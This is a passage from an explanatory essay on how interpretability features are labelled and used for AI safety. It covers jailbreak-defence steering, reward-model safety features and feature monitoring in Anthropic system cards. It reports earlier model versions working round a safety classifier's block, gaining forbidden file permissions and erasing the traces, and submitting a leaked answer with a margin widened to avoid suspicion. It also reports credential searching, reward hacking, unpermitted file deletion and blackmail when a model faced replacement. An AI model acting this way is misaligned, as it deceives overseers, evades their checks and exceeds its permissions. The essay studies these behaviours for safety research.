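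Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness clusters and tested it on harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered because the wording was persuasive. Latent Guard identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so "harmful" may itself be too coarse a label. A later method, *HARC* (2026), treats the two directions as separable and trains models to link them more closely.

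Other traits counted as part of safety can also change independently. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, used a feature selected for sycophancy while training a 35-billion-parameter model. Sycophancy fell by 62.0%, while refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, both compared with ordinary training on the same data. Randomly chosen features could match the gain in refusal.

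### Ranking features by human preferences

Developers often train assistants using a reward model, which scores possible answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that an annotator chose and one that they rejected. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features inside two small reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 pairs from the public datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.

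They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations and added up each feature's activity over all the chosen answers and over all the rejected ones. They then ranked the features by the size of this score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here *h*⁺ is the feature's total activity on chosen answers, *h*⁻ is its total activity on rejected ones, and *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all features. Including *C* stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Suppose a feature for the words "I cannot" has a total of 900 on chosen answers and 300 on rejected ones, and *C* is 300. Its score is 600 / 1,500, or 0.4. A positive score puts a feature on the "safe" side and a negative one on the "unsafe" side.

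Chosen and rejected answers could differ in many ways other than safety, such as length or politeness. Shi and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o the passages that activate each top-ranked feature and asked it to rate the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. All 32 features they used were rated 5. On 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. But the instructions define a 5 as "Strongly safety-related (e.g. unsafe content or refusal)", so the top rating covers both threats and polite refusals to write them. People and GPT-4o could therefore both give a feature a 5 while disagreeing about which of the two it responds to.

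GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature, number 1472, as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the procedure counts it as a safe feature, because its score of +0.59 means it was at least 3.9 times as active on chosen answers as on rejected ones. The feature may be more active on chosen answers because a good refusal often names what it refuses, as in "I can't write a story that mocks poor people". As with Claude's feature for internal conflicts, suppressing this one because of its description could make things worse.

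Feature 11702 has the opposite mismatch. It is named "harmful or unsafe content", and Shi and colleagues list it among the features linked to unsafe behaviour, but the person who examined its passages wrote that it fires in contexts about avoiding violence and showing respect. The printed examples suggest why. A user asks for tips on performing a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen answer gives the tips, and the rejected one declines because this is "not a safe or positive activity to encourage". If the feature fires on moralising refusals, and annotators disliked such refusals when the request was harmless, then it was linked to unsafe behaviour because those refusals were unhelpful.

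To improve the preference data, Shi and colleagues combined the 32 features into a score for each pair of answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(h^+)}{|T^+|} - \frac{\Phi(h^-)}{|T^-|}$$

Φ is the total activity of the safe features in an answer minus that of the unsafe ones, and |*T*| is the answer's length in tokens. A low score means the rejected answer looks safer than the chosen one. The researchers removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained new reward models on the rest. On a standard test of safety judgements, the smaller model improved from 92.30 to 94.20 and the larger one from 94.86 to 96.46. Removing random pairs instead gave 92.97 and 94.32.

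These gains are small and depend on the settings. Using 16 features instead of 32 reduced the smaller model's result to 92.97, the same as random removal. The reverse experiment provides stronger evidence, since corrupting high-scoring pairs lowered safety scores far more than corrupting random ones. The 32 features evidently carry information about which pairs matter for safety, but the names given to individual features are much less well supported.

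The names also matter for what the method removes. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen answer gives literary advice, and the rejected one takes the question literally and refuses. The annotator made the sensible choice, but the pair's printed score is −1.39. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they removed this pair. Removing many such pairs would take away the examples from which a reward model learns not to reward needless refusals.

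The researchers tested the causal effect of one feature, whose description mentions refusing to engage in harmful activities and promoting peace and unity. Multiplying its activity by five raised the reward for the chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. This supports the claim that the feature raises the scores of answers in safety-related conversations, though the sample is small, and for rejected answers they report only one pair's result.

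### "Gates" that rarely restore a refusal

About 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt, and most interpretability methods ignore them. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that a feature can be inactive for two reasons. Either nothing in the prompt would activate it, or the prompt promotes its activation but other active features inhibit it. They call the second kind suppressed, and they looked for suppressed features that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests.

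Calling a feature a "suppressor" requires knowing how it affects another feature. Swain and Dutta took their measure of this effect from attribution graphs, the diagrams that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 to trace circuits. The strength of a connection is the dot product of the first feature's direction and the second feature's detecting weights. In the toy dictionary with food, money and betrayal, the direction for food is (1, 0) and the weights for betrayal are (−½, −½). If the two features were in successive layers, the connection would be −½, so food would reduce betrayal's activity. The calculation needs no labels, and researchers can test it by intervention. When Swain and Dutta strongly amplified the features with negative connections to a safety feature, the safety feature's activity fell by 42% on average, compared with 6% when they amplified random active features from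 the same layers. The name "suppressor" is therefore well supported for this part of the circuit.

They rank the safety features by what they call counterfactual activation potential:

$$\mathrm{CAP} = z_\alpha \cdot z_\gamma \cdot \mathrm{SC}$$

The first term measures how strongly prompts push the feature towards firing, and the second measures how strongly other features suppress it. Both are in standard deviations above or below the average for the model's safety features. SC is the share of refusals that disappear when researchers switch the feature off.

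The score can be high when two of its three terms are negative, because their product is positive, although Swain and Dutta describe it as high only when all three terms are high. In Llama 3.2 1B, the feature ranked second on the list of suppressed features has the terms −0.485, −2.606 and 0.604, which multiply to 0.763. It ranks this high even though prompts push it less than average and other features hold it down far less than average.

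Gemini 3.0 Flash named the features in a separate step. It compared the answers of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, before and after the researchers switched a feature off, and proposed a role for each of ten features. The table shows six of them, and its last column gives the results of the reverse test, in which the researchers took prompts that had got past the model's refusal and restored one feature to the level it had when the model refused.

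| Name of the feature | Refusals lost with it off | Refusals regained with it restored |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Information Disclosure Gate | 85.2% | 10.0% |
| Direct Action Imperative Gate | 82.4% | 0.0% |
| Content Dissemination / Distribution Gate | 65.9% | 5.6% |
| Broad Spectrum Content Moderation Gate | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Disinformation / Reputational Harm Moderator | 57.5% | 5.6% |
| Broad-Spectrum Safety Sentinel | 49.0% | 30.0% |

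The effects in the middle column are large, so these features matter for refusal. But across all ten features, restoring a single one brought back the refusal in only 27 of 182 cases. Similarly, taking one bulb out of a string of old-fashioned Christmas lights darkens the whole string, but putting one back doesn't help if others are missing. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal works like "a distributed conjunction rather than … a single gate". Yet six of the ten names contain the word "gate", which suggests a part that can stop a harmful request by itself.

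Other words in the names also imply more than the tests showed. The name "Safety Sentinel" suggests a feature that watches for danger, but the feature is only 1.09 times as active on refused prompts as on harmless ones. Most of the requests behind the "Direct Action Imperative Gate" are short commands beginning with verbs such as "share" and "suggest", so the feature might respond partly to commands as such. Measuring its activity on a harmless command such as "share this recipe" would help to settle this. According to its description, the confidentiality feature "controls the model's understanding that it should not comply". This attributes an understanding to the model, based on answers that changed when the feature was off.

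Such language is even odder because the model, Gemma 2 2B, is a base model that nobody had trained as an assistant that moderates content. Swain and Dutta note that it tends to continue text rather than follow instructions, and that it refuses by deflecting or by repeating the prompt. Pairs of judge models agreed on whether an answer was a refusal in 85.6% to 91.1% of cases. A more modest name for one of these features would be "often needed for deflecting requests to share harmful material".

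### A defence that ignores the descriptions

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, chose features without reading their labels, because they considered current automatic descriptions too limited. Their method, CC-Delta, defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and surround it with misleading context, so the researchers could compare a feature's activity on the same words with and without that context.

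For each of 2,020 pairs of prompts, they averaged every feature's activity over the words of the request and subtracted the average with the context from the average without it. They dropped features that changed in almost every pair, since these probably reflect formatting, and kept those whose differences leaned consistently in one direction. They ranked the rest by

$$R_f = \frac{|\mathrm{median}(d_f)|}{\mathrm{sd}(d_f) + \epsilon}$$

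where *d* is the set of differences for feature *f*, sd is their standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature ranks high if the context changes it by a similar amount each time. While the model runs, the defence moves the top features back towards their levels without the misleading context.

The method worked on all four models tested. With the settings limited so that no measure of general usefulness fell by more than ten points, the safety score rose from 67.5 to 74.1 out of 100 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.3 to 70.4 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Under the same limit, an ordinary contrast vector gave scores of 67.4 and 57.3 respectively. The features also helped against kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had not used to choose them.

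Assogba and colleagues looked up the features' labels only afterwards. For Llama, the first feature was labelled as legal issues around freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant. The second was labelled as web links and citations, but the researchers could see no pattern in its passages. The next two were labelled as music artists and health-conscious drinks, and others in the top 25 as Java classes and circular shapes. Four had no recorded passages to describe. A search of the dictionary's labels for "harm" or "safety" would have missed nearly all of these features.

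Some of the labels may be wrong. The researchers read the passages behind the music feature and found that many mentioned dangerous behaviour or other sensitive subjects. Without the misleading context, 20 of the 25 features have almost the same average activity, between 10.7 and 11.0, which would be strange if they responded to drinks, Java and circles. They might instead respond to something that all the plain requests share, such as coming at the start of the user's message. Putting the same requests after harmless text of similar length would show whether the features react to misleading context or to any context.

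The experiment supports a causal claim about the group of features but provides little evidence about individual ones. Good protection usually required tens or hundreds of features, and the researchers did not test the free-speech feature by itself. They also show that once the features and strength are fixed, the defence is ordinary steering with one fixed vector, which would be the same whatever the features were labelled.

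Calling this vector "safety" would hide the fact that it also makes models worse at following instructions. On one test of this, Llama's score fell from 84.5 to 77.7 and Qwen's from 80.2 to 72.8, and across models the losses grew roughly in line with the safety gains. Scores on knowledge tests fell much less. The selected features may therefore be partly about doing what the prompt asks, which ordinary users rely on even though jailbreaks exploit it.

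### Whose standard of harm

Each label in these studies relies on somebody's decision about which requests or answers are harmful, not on a measurement of harm itself. These decisions come from different sources.

In Shi and colleagues' method, the annotators' preferences determine whether a feature is labelled safe or unsafe. If they had preferred the other answer in every pair, *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ would swap and every score would change sign, so a safe feature would be labelled unsafe even though its activations were the same. GPT-4o then decides whether the feature concerns safety, using a scale that the researchers wrote. The two standards can conflict. In one pair, a user wants to make an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The annotator preferred an answer that explains the steps and warns that the legality is unclear over one that refuses to help with "illegal activities".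 On a feature that GPT-4o described as refusing illegal or unethical requests, this pair scores −3.94, which is strongly unsafe. A film studio might agree with GPT-4o, while many users would side with the annotator.

Swain and Dutta start from what a model refuses. In a model trained as an assistant, this largely reflects the developer's policy, as far as training succeeded in teaching it. But Gemini classified the answers as refusals or as harmful, so the results also depend on Gemini's standard, and Gemini then wrote the names too. CC-Delta defines harm by 808 requests from two public benchmarks, and its safety score averages the verdicts of two automatic judges, one of which is GPT-4o mini. Zhao and colleagues detect refusal by looking for certain phrases in the answer, so they need a standard only for harmfulness, which comes from how they sorted the requests in advance.

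Whose standard a researcher uses hardly matters for a request to build a bomb, but it does for copyright, insults between friends and violence in games, which all appear in the preference data. To find out which standard a "harmful" feature follows, a researcher could collect requests on which annotators, rating models and developers' policies disagree, and count how often the feature matches each. If it fires on the cartoon request but not on the requests that only GPT-4o would allow, its label should mention GPT-4o.

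## "Strategic manipulation" and "guilt" in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic uses labelled features as evidence in several of its system cards, which describe new models and the tests run on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers a model so capable at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners. In the alignment chapter, the researchers report that a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated while the model was planning to empty some files, and "strategic manipulation" features did so while it covered up rule violations.

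The most serious episodes all come from earlier versions of the model. Cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and the researchers saw no clear case in the final version.

### How a feature flags a transcript

The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They listed in advance the concepts they wanted to monitor, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. An automated pipeline then built contrastive pairs for these concepts. A pair for deception might be an email that hides a late delivery and a matching one that admits it. The researchers used the pairs to find features corresponding to each concept, and added other features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

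They applied these features to transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. They used the features only for monitoring and never as a direct training signal. For each transcript *t* and feature *i*, they took the highest activation at any token *k* and flagged the transcript if

$$\max_{k \in t} f_i(x_k) \ge q_i$$

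where *q* with the index *i* is the value that only 1% of the transcripts in a calibration set reach.

A threshold like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, however well the model behaves. With 50 features that varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Longer transcripts are also more likely to be flagged because they contain more tokens. If a feature exceeds its threshold by chance at one token in 100,000, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of being flagged, and one of 50,000 tokens has about a 39% chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number of features or mention a correction for length.

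A flag is therefore only a reason to look at a transcript. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading text about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. They filtered the remaining clusters for troubling behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

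By discarding those clusters, the researchers concede that the labels are mostly topic labels. If a "deception" feature fired only when the model deceived someone, they would have had no such clusters to discard. The detection claim, that the model itself did what the label names, comes from whoever reads the transcript and judges what the model did. The researchers don't report how many clusters they discarded, so nobody outside the company can work out how often a flag was right. Because of the filtering, a transcript could appear among the published examples only if it contained both an active feature and notable behaviour, so finding the two together there is no evidence that they generally go together.

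In the chapter on the model's welfare, the researchers are just as cautious about individual features. Features for "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" fired while the model was discussing its own circumstances, but it was writing about "performing contentment" at the time. The researchers say the activations don't obviously indicate anything beyond the content of the text.

A monitor can be useful even if its labels are imprecise. A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged a transcript in which the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. "Strategic manipulation" is an odd name for this snooping, since it isn't clear whom the model was manipulating, but a developer would still want to know about it.

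### A "guilt" feature and a missing tool

One training task called for deleting some files as part of a code change. Because of a bug in the task, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. The feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model was considering emptying the files.

Anthropic worried that if the model represents a workaround as morally wrong and training rewards the workaround anyway, the model could learn to ignore instructions in other situations too. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on an attitude claim, and the evidence for that claim is one feature firing in one transcript. With a word like "guilt", it is hard to separate the detection claim from the attitude claim, because guilt involves regarding one's own act as wrong. The feature might be responding to something weaker, such as an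 admission that a plan does not quite follow the instructions.

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by repeating the task with an added sentence saying that emptying the files is fine. A feature for guilt should then stop firing, while a feature for makeshift solutions should keep firing. Without such a test or any steering, the evidence supports only the claim about the feature's topic, which rests on its top-activating passages.

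Few people would agree with the label's verdict, since the task required removing the files and the people who set it up were at fault. The flag still drew attention to a buggy task, and the researchers say that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped them find and fix other poorly framed tasks. The feature can be useful for that purpose whether or not the model represents anything as wrong.

### Breaking a rule without thinking it wrong

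In another episode, a safety classifier, a separate system that checks what the model is about to do, blocked the model from writing a risky permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, but then planned a version of the script in which the user would add the setting later. The classifier blocked this too, and the model then stopped and wrote a clean script.

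A "policy violation" feature fired when the model first tried to include the setting and again when it acknowledged the block. As it wrote out the workaround, features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text there didn't mention any of these. This is better evidence than the emptied files case, because a feature that only tracks the topic of the text would have had little to respond to. It supports a detection claim for this one transcript, namely that the features fired while the model was getting around a check.

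The evidence gives less support to the attitude claim. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into sentences, and its output described the workaround as something the task legitimately required. They concluded that the features indicate that the model is circumventing a check, "not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". Similarly, a driver who crosses a solid white line to let an ambulance through knows that this is against the rules but thinks it is right.

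The "secrecy" label is doubtful even as a description. The model planned to tell the user in a comment to add the setting, so it was not keeping the plan from the user. It may have been trying to get the script past the classifier, in which case "evasion" would be a better word. The researchers don't report steering any of these features in this episode, so there is no evidence that the features caused the behavior.

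### Covering up

In the most serious episode, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to edit. It found a way to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, using a change that it set up to remove itself afterwards. It described its approach as "sneaky". In a code comment, it gave a harmless reason for the removal, to keep later comparisons between files clean. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model wrote the line that carried out the plan, and "strategic manipulation" features fired as it cleaned up.

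The detection claim has reasonable support here, since the model did remove the traces of a change it was not allowed to make. But programmers often remove temporary changes for innocent reasons, and Anthropic accepts that the reason in the comment is technically plausible. The system card lacks a comparison with sessions in which the model cleans up after a permitted change. If the same features fire just as strongly in those sessions, they represent cleaning up in general.

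This episode also has the strongest evidence of intent of the three so far, including the word "sneaky", the design of the change and the verbalizer's description of the removal as "cleanup to avoid detection". Most of this evidence comes from sources other than the labelled features. It would be more convincing if researchers had rerun the session and told the model that nobody would inspect the files, to see whether it still removed the traces.

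Another cover-up allows a comparison within a single transcript. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the margin of error so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

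No worrying features were active while the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly, and features for avoiding suspicion fired while the model chose the margin of error. The features therefore distinguished the model's accidental discovery of the answer from its later use of it. However, the text had also changed, because the model was now writing about having seen the answer. Its written reasoning about an implausibly tight result would have been enough to alert a human reader without any features.

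This episode also shows how a loaded label can change how a true statement is interpreted. When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features for "just following orders" and for rationalising theft were active. Anthropic's researchers took this to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as "a somewhat disingenuous excuse". But they had already concluded from low feature activation that the search was an accident. The model's explanation is true of the search but false of the submission, and the features don't show which of the two the model was representing.

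### Amplifying "unsafe and risky code"

None of the episodes above included a test of what the features do. The central experiment used a different session, in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it and said so. When the user replied that the model had done this before, it started searching the computer for credentials, including another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired occasionally during the session and peaked when the model suggested its most intrusive step.

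The researchers had the model continue this session many times while they amplified or suppressed the feature at various strengths. A judge model determined how often the model kept searching for credentials, and the researchers also recorded how often it refused to go on. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as the label would suggest. The model attempted the task by ordinary means, without considering looking for credentials in places it shouldn't. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model described the task as unsafe and declined to proceed. This happened at strengths well below those that made its output incoherent.

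In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more frequent, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic mentions this without showing the data, so readers can't judge how large or common the effect was.

The researchers explain the pattern by proposing that the feature has two roles. It represents the content of the risky action, which makes the action more likely to come up as an option, and it also carries a negative connotation, which can trigger a refusal if strong enough. Suppose the risky action comes up with probability *p*, and the model then refuses with probability *r*. The probability of misconduct is *p*(1 − *r*). The numbers in this table are invented to show how the pattern could arise.

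| State of the feature | *p* | *r* | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Unsteered | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Moderately amplified | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Strongly amplified | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The models in the top and bottom rows have the same rate of misconduct, but only the one in the bottom row recognises the danger.

To support the claim that the feature has a negative connotation, the researchers compared its direction with emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all unpleasant and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity is slight, since at a cosine of 0.13 each vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The refusals are stronger evidence, because a general disturbance of the model probably wouldn't produce explanations of why the task was unsafe. However, the researchers don't report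 a control with random directions for this experiment, though they do for another in the same card.

The experiment supports the claim that the feature affects the model's behaviour, but not the simpler claim, suggested by the label, that more of the feature means more unsafe behaviour. Switching off "unsafe and risky code" because of its name would have had a good result in this session, where the model had an ordinary route to fall back on. The same change could be harmful when a user directly asks for something dangerous, because the risky action is then already in the prompt and the model has to recognise the risk and refuse. If these refusals depend on the feature at its normal strength, switching it off would remove them. The researchers didn't test this, but they found that features for transgressive actions encourage the action in some contexts and inhibit it in others. Similarly,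 amplifying the "internal conflicts" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model more truthful.

The feature is also hard to use for monitoring, because a high reading may come just before a refusal. The researchers found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so even the result of a careful test on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Relaxed and destructive

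Pleasant-sounding names are no better a guide than unpleasant ones. The emotion vectors come from a method that Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* introduced for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted the pattern of activations characteristic of each. In one check, they used a prompt in which a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and changed only the number giving the dose. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose toward dangerous levels.

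For Mythos Preview, the researchers collected internal coding sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each session off just before the destructive act and had the model continue from there under different kinds of steering:

- Adding vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions.
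- Adding vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.
- Adding vectors for careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the same effects as the negative emotions.

Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active, and negative ones less active, in the steps before a destructive action than before a harmless continuation. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, the causal claim is fairly convincing for this type of behaviour. Anthropic had not expected the result, and suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately while negative ones make it reason further before acting.

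The earlier results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem to show the opposite. An unreleased version of that model blackmailed someone in 22% of trials in which it faced replacement. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Likewise, "desperate" increased cheating on impossible programming tasks and "calm" reduced it. Both sets of results can be true, because the models and the kinds of misconduct differ. But together they rule out making models calmer as a general way to make them safer.

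A lower rate of misconduct can also be misleading. In the earlier study, moderately amplifying "anger" increased blackmail. With strong amplification, the model revealed an executive's affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. A measure that counts only blackmail would record this as an improvement.

Anthropic's researchers defend using emotional words for these vectors. They argue that calling a model "desperate" describes a specific, measurable pattern with important effects on behaviour, and that people who avoid such language are likely to miss those effects. They add that this does not show that the model feels anything. If we apply McDermott's test and rename the vector E-47, the finding that it increases cheating is unaffected. But the researchers also suggest that training on text with examples of healthy emotional regulation could improve a model's behaviour. This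 suggestion is much less natural under the new name, because it assumes that the vector works somewhat like the human emotion.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions this assumption by rereading the published results for Mythos Preview. One hypothesis is that the vectors represent something that works like an emotion and drives the model's behaviour. Peiris favours a second hypothesis, that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly overlap with the model's representations of them.

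Steering can't easily distinguish between these hypotheses. Suppose the direction that drives cheating represents "no legitimate options left", and the "desperate" vector has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Adding 10 units of the "desperate" vector then moves the activation 6 units along that direction, so cheating increases even if desperation doesn't cause it.

One of Peiris's main examples is Mythos Preview's attempt to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model tried, and less active when it settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris argues that satisfaction makes little sense here because the model had achieved nothing, whereas a representation of "finished work" would fit. But people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out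 to be wrong, so the example would count against the emotional reading only if the model represented its proof as a failure.

Peiris also relies on the finding that amplifying "desperate" increased cheating without making the model's text sound desperate. Peiris thinks a real driver should have shown in the output. Anthropic's researchers instead concluded from the same result that an internal state can affect what a model does without affecting its tone. Later in the paper, Peiris writes that this steering "changed the output register but not the behavioural outcome", which is the reverse of the finding.

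Peiris's most useful observation is that the system card reports different measurements for the cover-ups and the failed tasks. It reports SAE features and verbalizer outputs for the two cover-ups but no emotion vectors, and emotion vectors for the failed tasks but no SAE features. Peiris proposes applying the missing tool in each case. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during a cover-up while the "concealment" features were strongly active, a monitor for desperation would miss the behaviour that developers most want to catch.

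That practical conclusion would hold whichever hypothesis is right, but the result wouldn't show which one is. A defender of the emotional reading could reply that the model covers things up without any emotion. Peiris also accepts names such as "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" as evidence of how the model represents its situation. Those features were chosen by starting from concepts that people had listed in advance, and Peiris makes a similar objection to the emotion vectors. The SAE did learn its dictionary without a preset list of concepts, though.

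### How later system cards use the labels

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) uses the same feature-monitoring method, which the company had also used for Opus 4.7. It adds an investigation in the opposite direction, in which a Claude-based agent started from transcripts that other methods had flagged as concerning and looked for features inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning. The most notable pattern it found was what the researchers call "knowing dishonesty", where the model's activations indicated that it knew its output was incorrect. They add that this dishonesty was not necessarily strategic.

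In one example, a user asked the model to describe an image that was not there. The model made up a description without mentioning in its reasoning that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature fired. This neutral label is better evidence of dishonesty than many "deception" labels because it refers to a specific fact. If the label is accurate, the model had that fact available when it wrote something that contradicted it. But this doesn't show that the model used the information or meant to mislead anyone.

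The other example is a "not legitimate" feature that fired when the model abandoned a correct claim because the user had objected. The model may have represented its new answer as illegitimate. It could equally have represented the user's objection that way, in which case the feature isn't evidence of how the model viewed its own conduct. Researchers could test this by checking whether the feature also fires when the model keeps its answer despite a bad objection.

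Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, relies mainly on trained probes and verbalizers. Researchers ran the probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, which gave far more complete coverage than the earlier samples. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking, in which the model used a reference solution it had found in the project's history. The case suggests that researchers should read what a probe flags before relying on its name, and that they could miss useful signals if they monitor only the probes with alarming names.

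The method changed again by November, for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with interpretability tools now reviews each transcript from the company's behavioural tests, and a judge rates the evidence for each internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the state is absent, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice.

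This scale improves on a list of active features because it separates a concept's presence from its apparent role in an action. But a judge's opinion that a state is connected to a choice doesn't test whether the state caused the choice. cheema similarly argues that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested alters its behaviour.

### From "represents" to "aware"

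The system card is more cautious in its detailed analyses than in its summaries. Its analysis of the credential search says that the features and the verbalizer provide no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong. Its summary of the cover-ups, near the start of the alignment chapter, says the activations indicate that earlier versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive". One of the three incidents in that summary appears to be the blocked permission setting, where the detailed analysis found that the model viewed its workaround as legitimate.

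Anthropic did something similar with the next models. In the detailed chapter, it warns that verbalizers can hallucinate and that their output doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about a concept or acting on it. But in the executive summary, it writes that its analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

"Aware" could mean only that the activations contain information about a rule. Most readers will take it to mean more, because knowledge usually separates deliberate wrongdoing from a mistake. An official or journalist who reads only the summary could reasonably conclude that the model knows it is doing wrong and does it anyway. That would be an attitude claim, and the episodes of the emptied files and the blocked setting don't support it.

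The difference matters for arguments about losing control of AI, many of which treat a system that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals as the main danger. Anthropic's researchers were fairly confident that the incidents with Mythos Preview were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, and didn't believe that any version they tested would act coherently towards some other unwanted outcome. But "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" sound like evidence of a system that deceives people for its own goals.

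The system card nevertheless says the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic had released, because it was more capable and people gave it more freedom to act. This argument for caution doesn't depend on the labels, because a model that gains forbidden permissions and erases the traces is dangerous to rely on whether or not it represents those actions as wrong.

Peiris applies the argument about labels to military policy. The paper opens with a study of simulated crises in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of cases and never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Peiris argues that if representations of a narrowing set of options drive such escalation, monitoring a model for desperation might not detect it, and steering the model towards calm might not prevent it. Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors and SAE features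 during such war games, which would provide the evidence the argument currently lacks.

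## Sentences in place of labels, and the finding that a model knows it is being tested

A feature's label, such as "strategic manipulation", stays the same every time the feature fires. An activation verbalizer, which produced several of the readings of Claude Mythos Preview, instead writes new sentences for each activation. These sentences can be far more specific than a label, so they are more useful when right but can be wrong in more ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic trains its verbalizers.

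### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where it would normally receive a word. A fixed prompt tells it to describe the activation's meaning in four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads these passages without seeing the activation and tries to reproduce its numbers. Researchers report its success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

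$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *h* with a hat is the reconstruction, and *h* with a bar is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the squared error is 0.24 when reconstructing from the descriptions and 0.80 when guessing the average, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

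The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with reconstruction accuracy as its score. The score doesn't depend on whether a description is true or, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, even readable. In some of their early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

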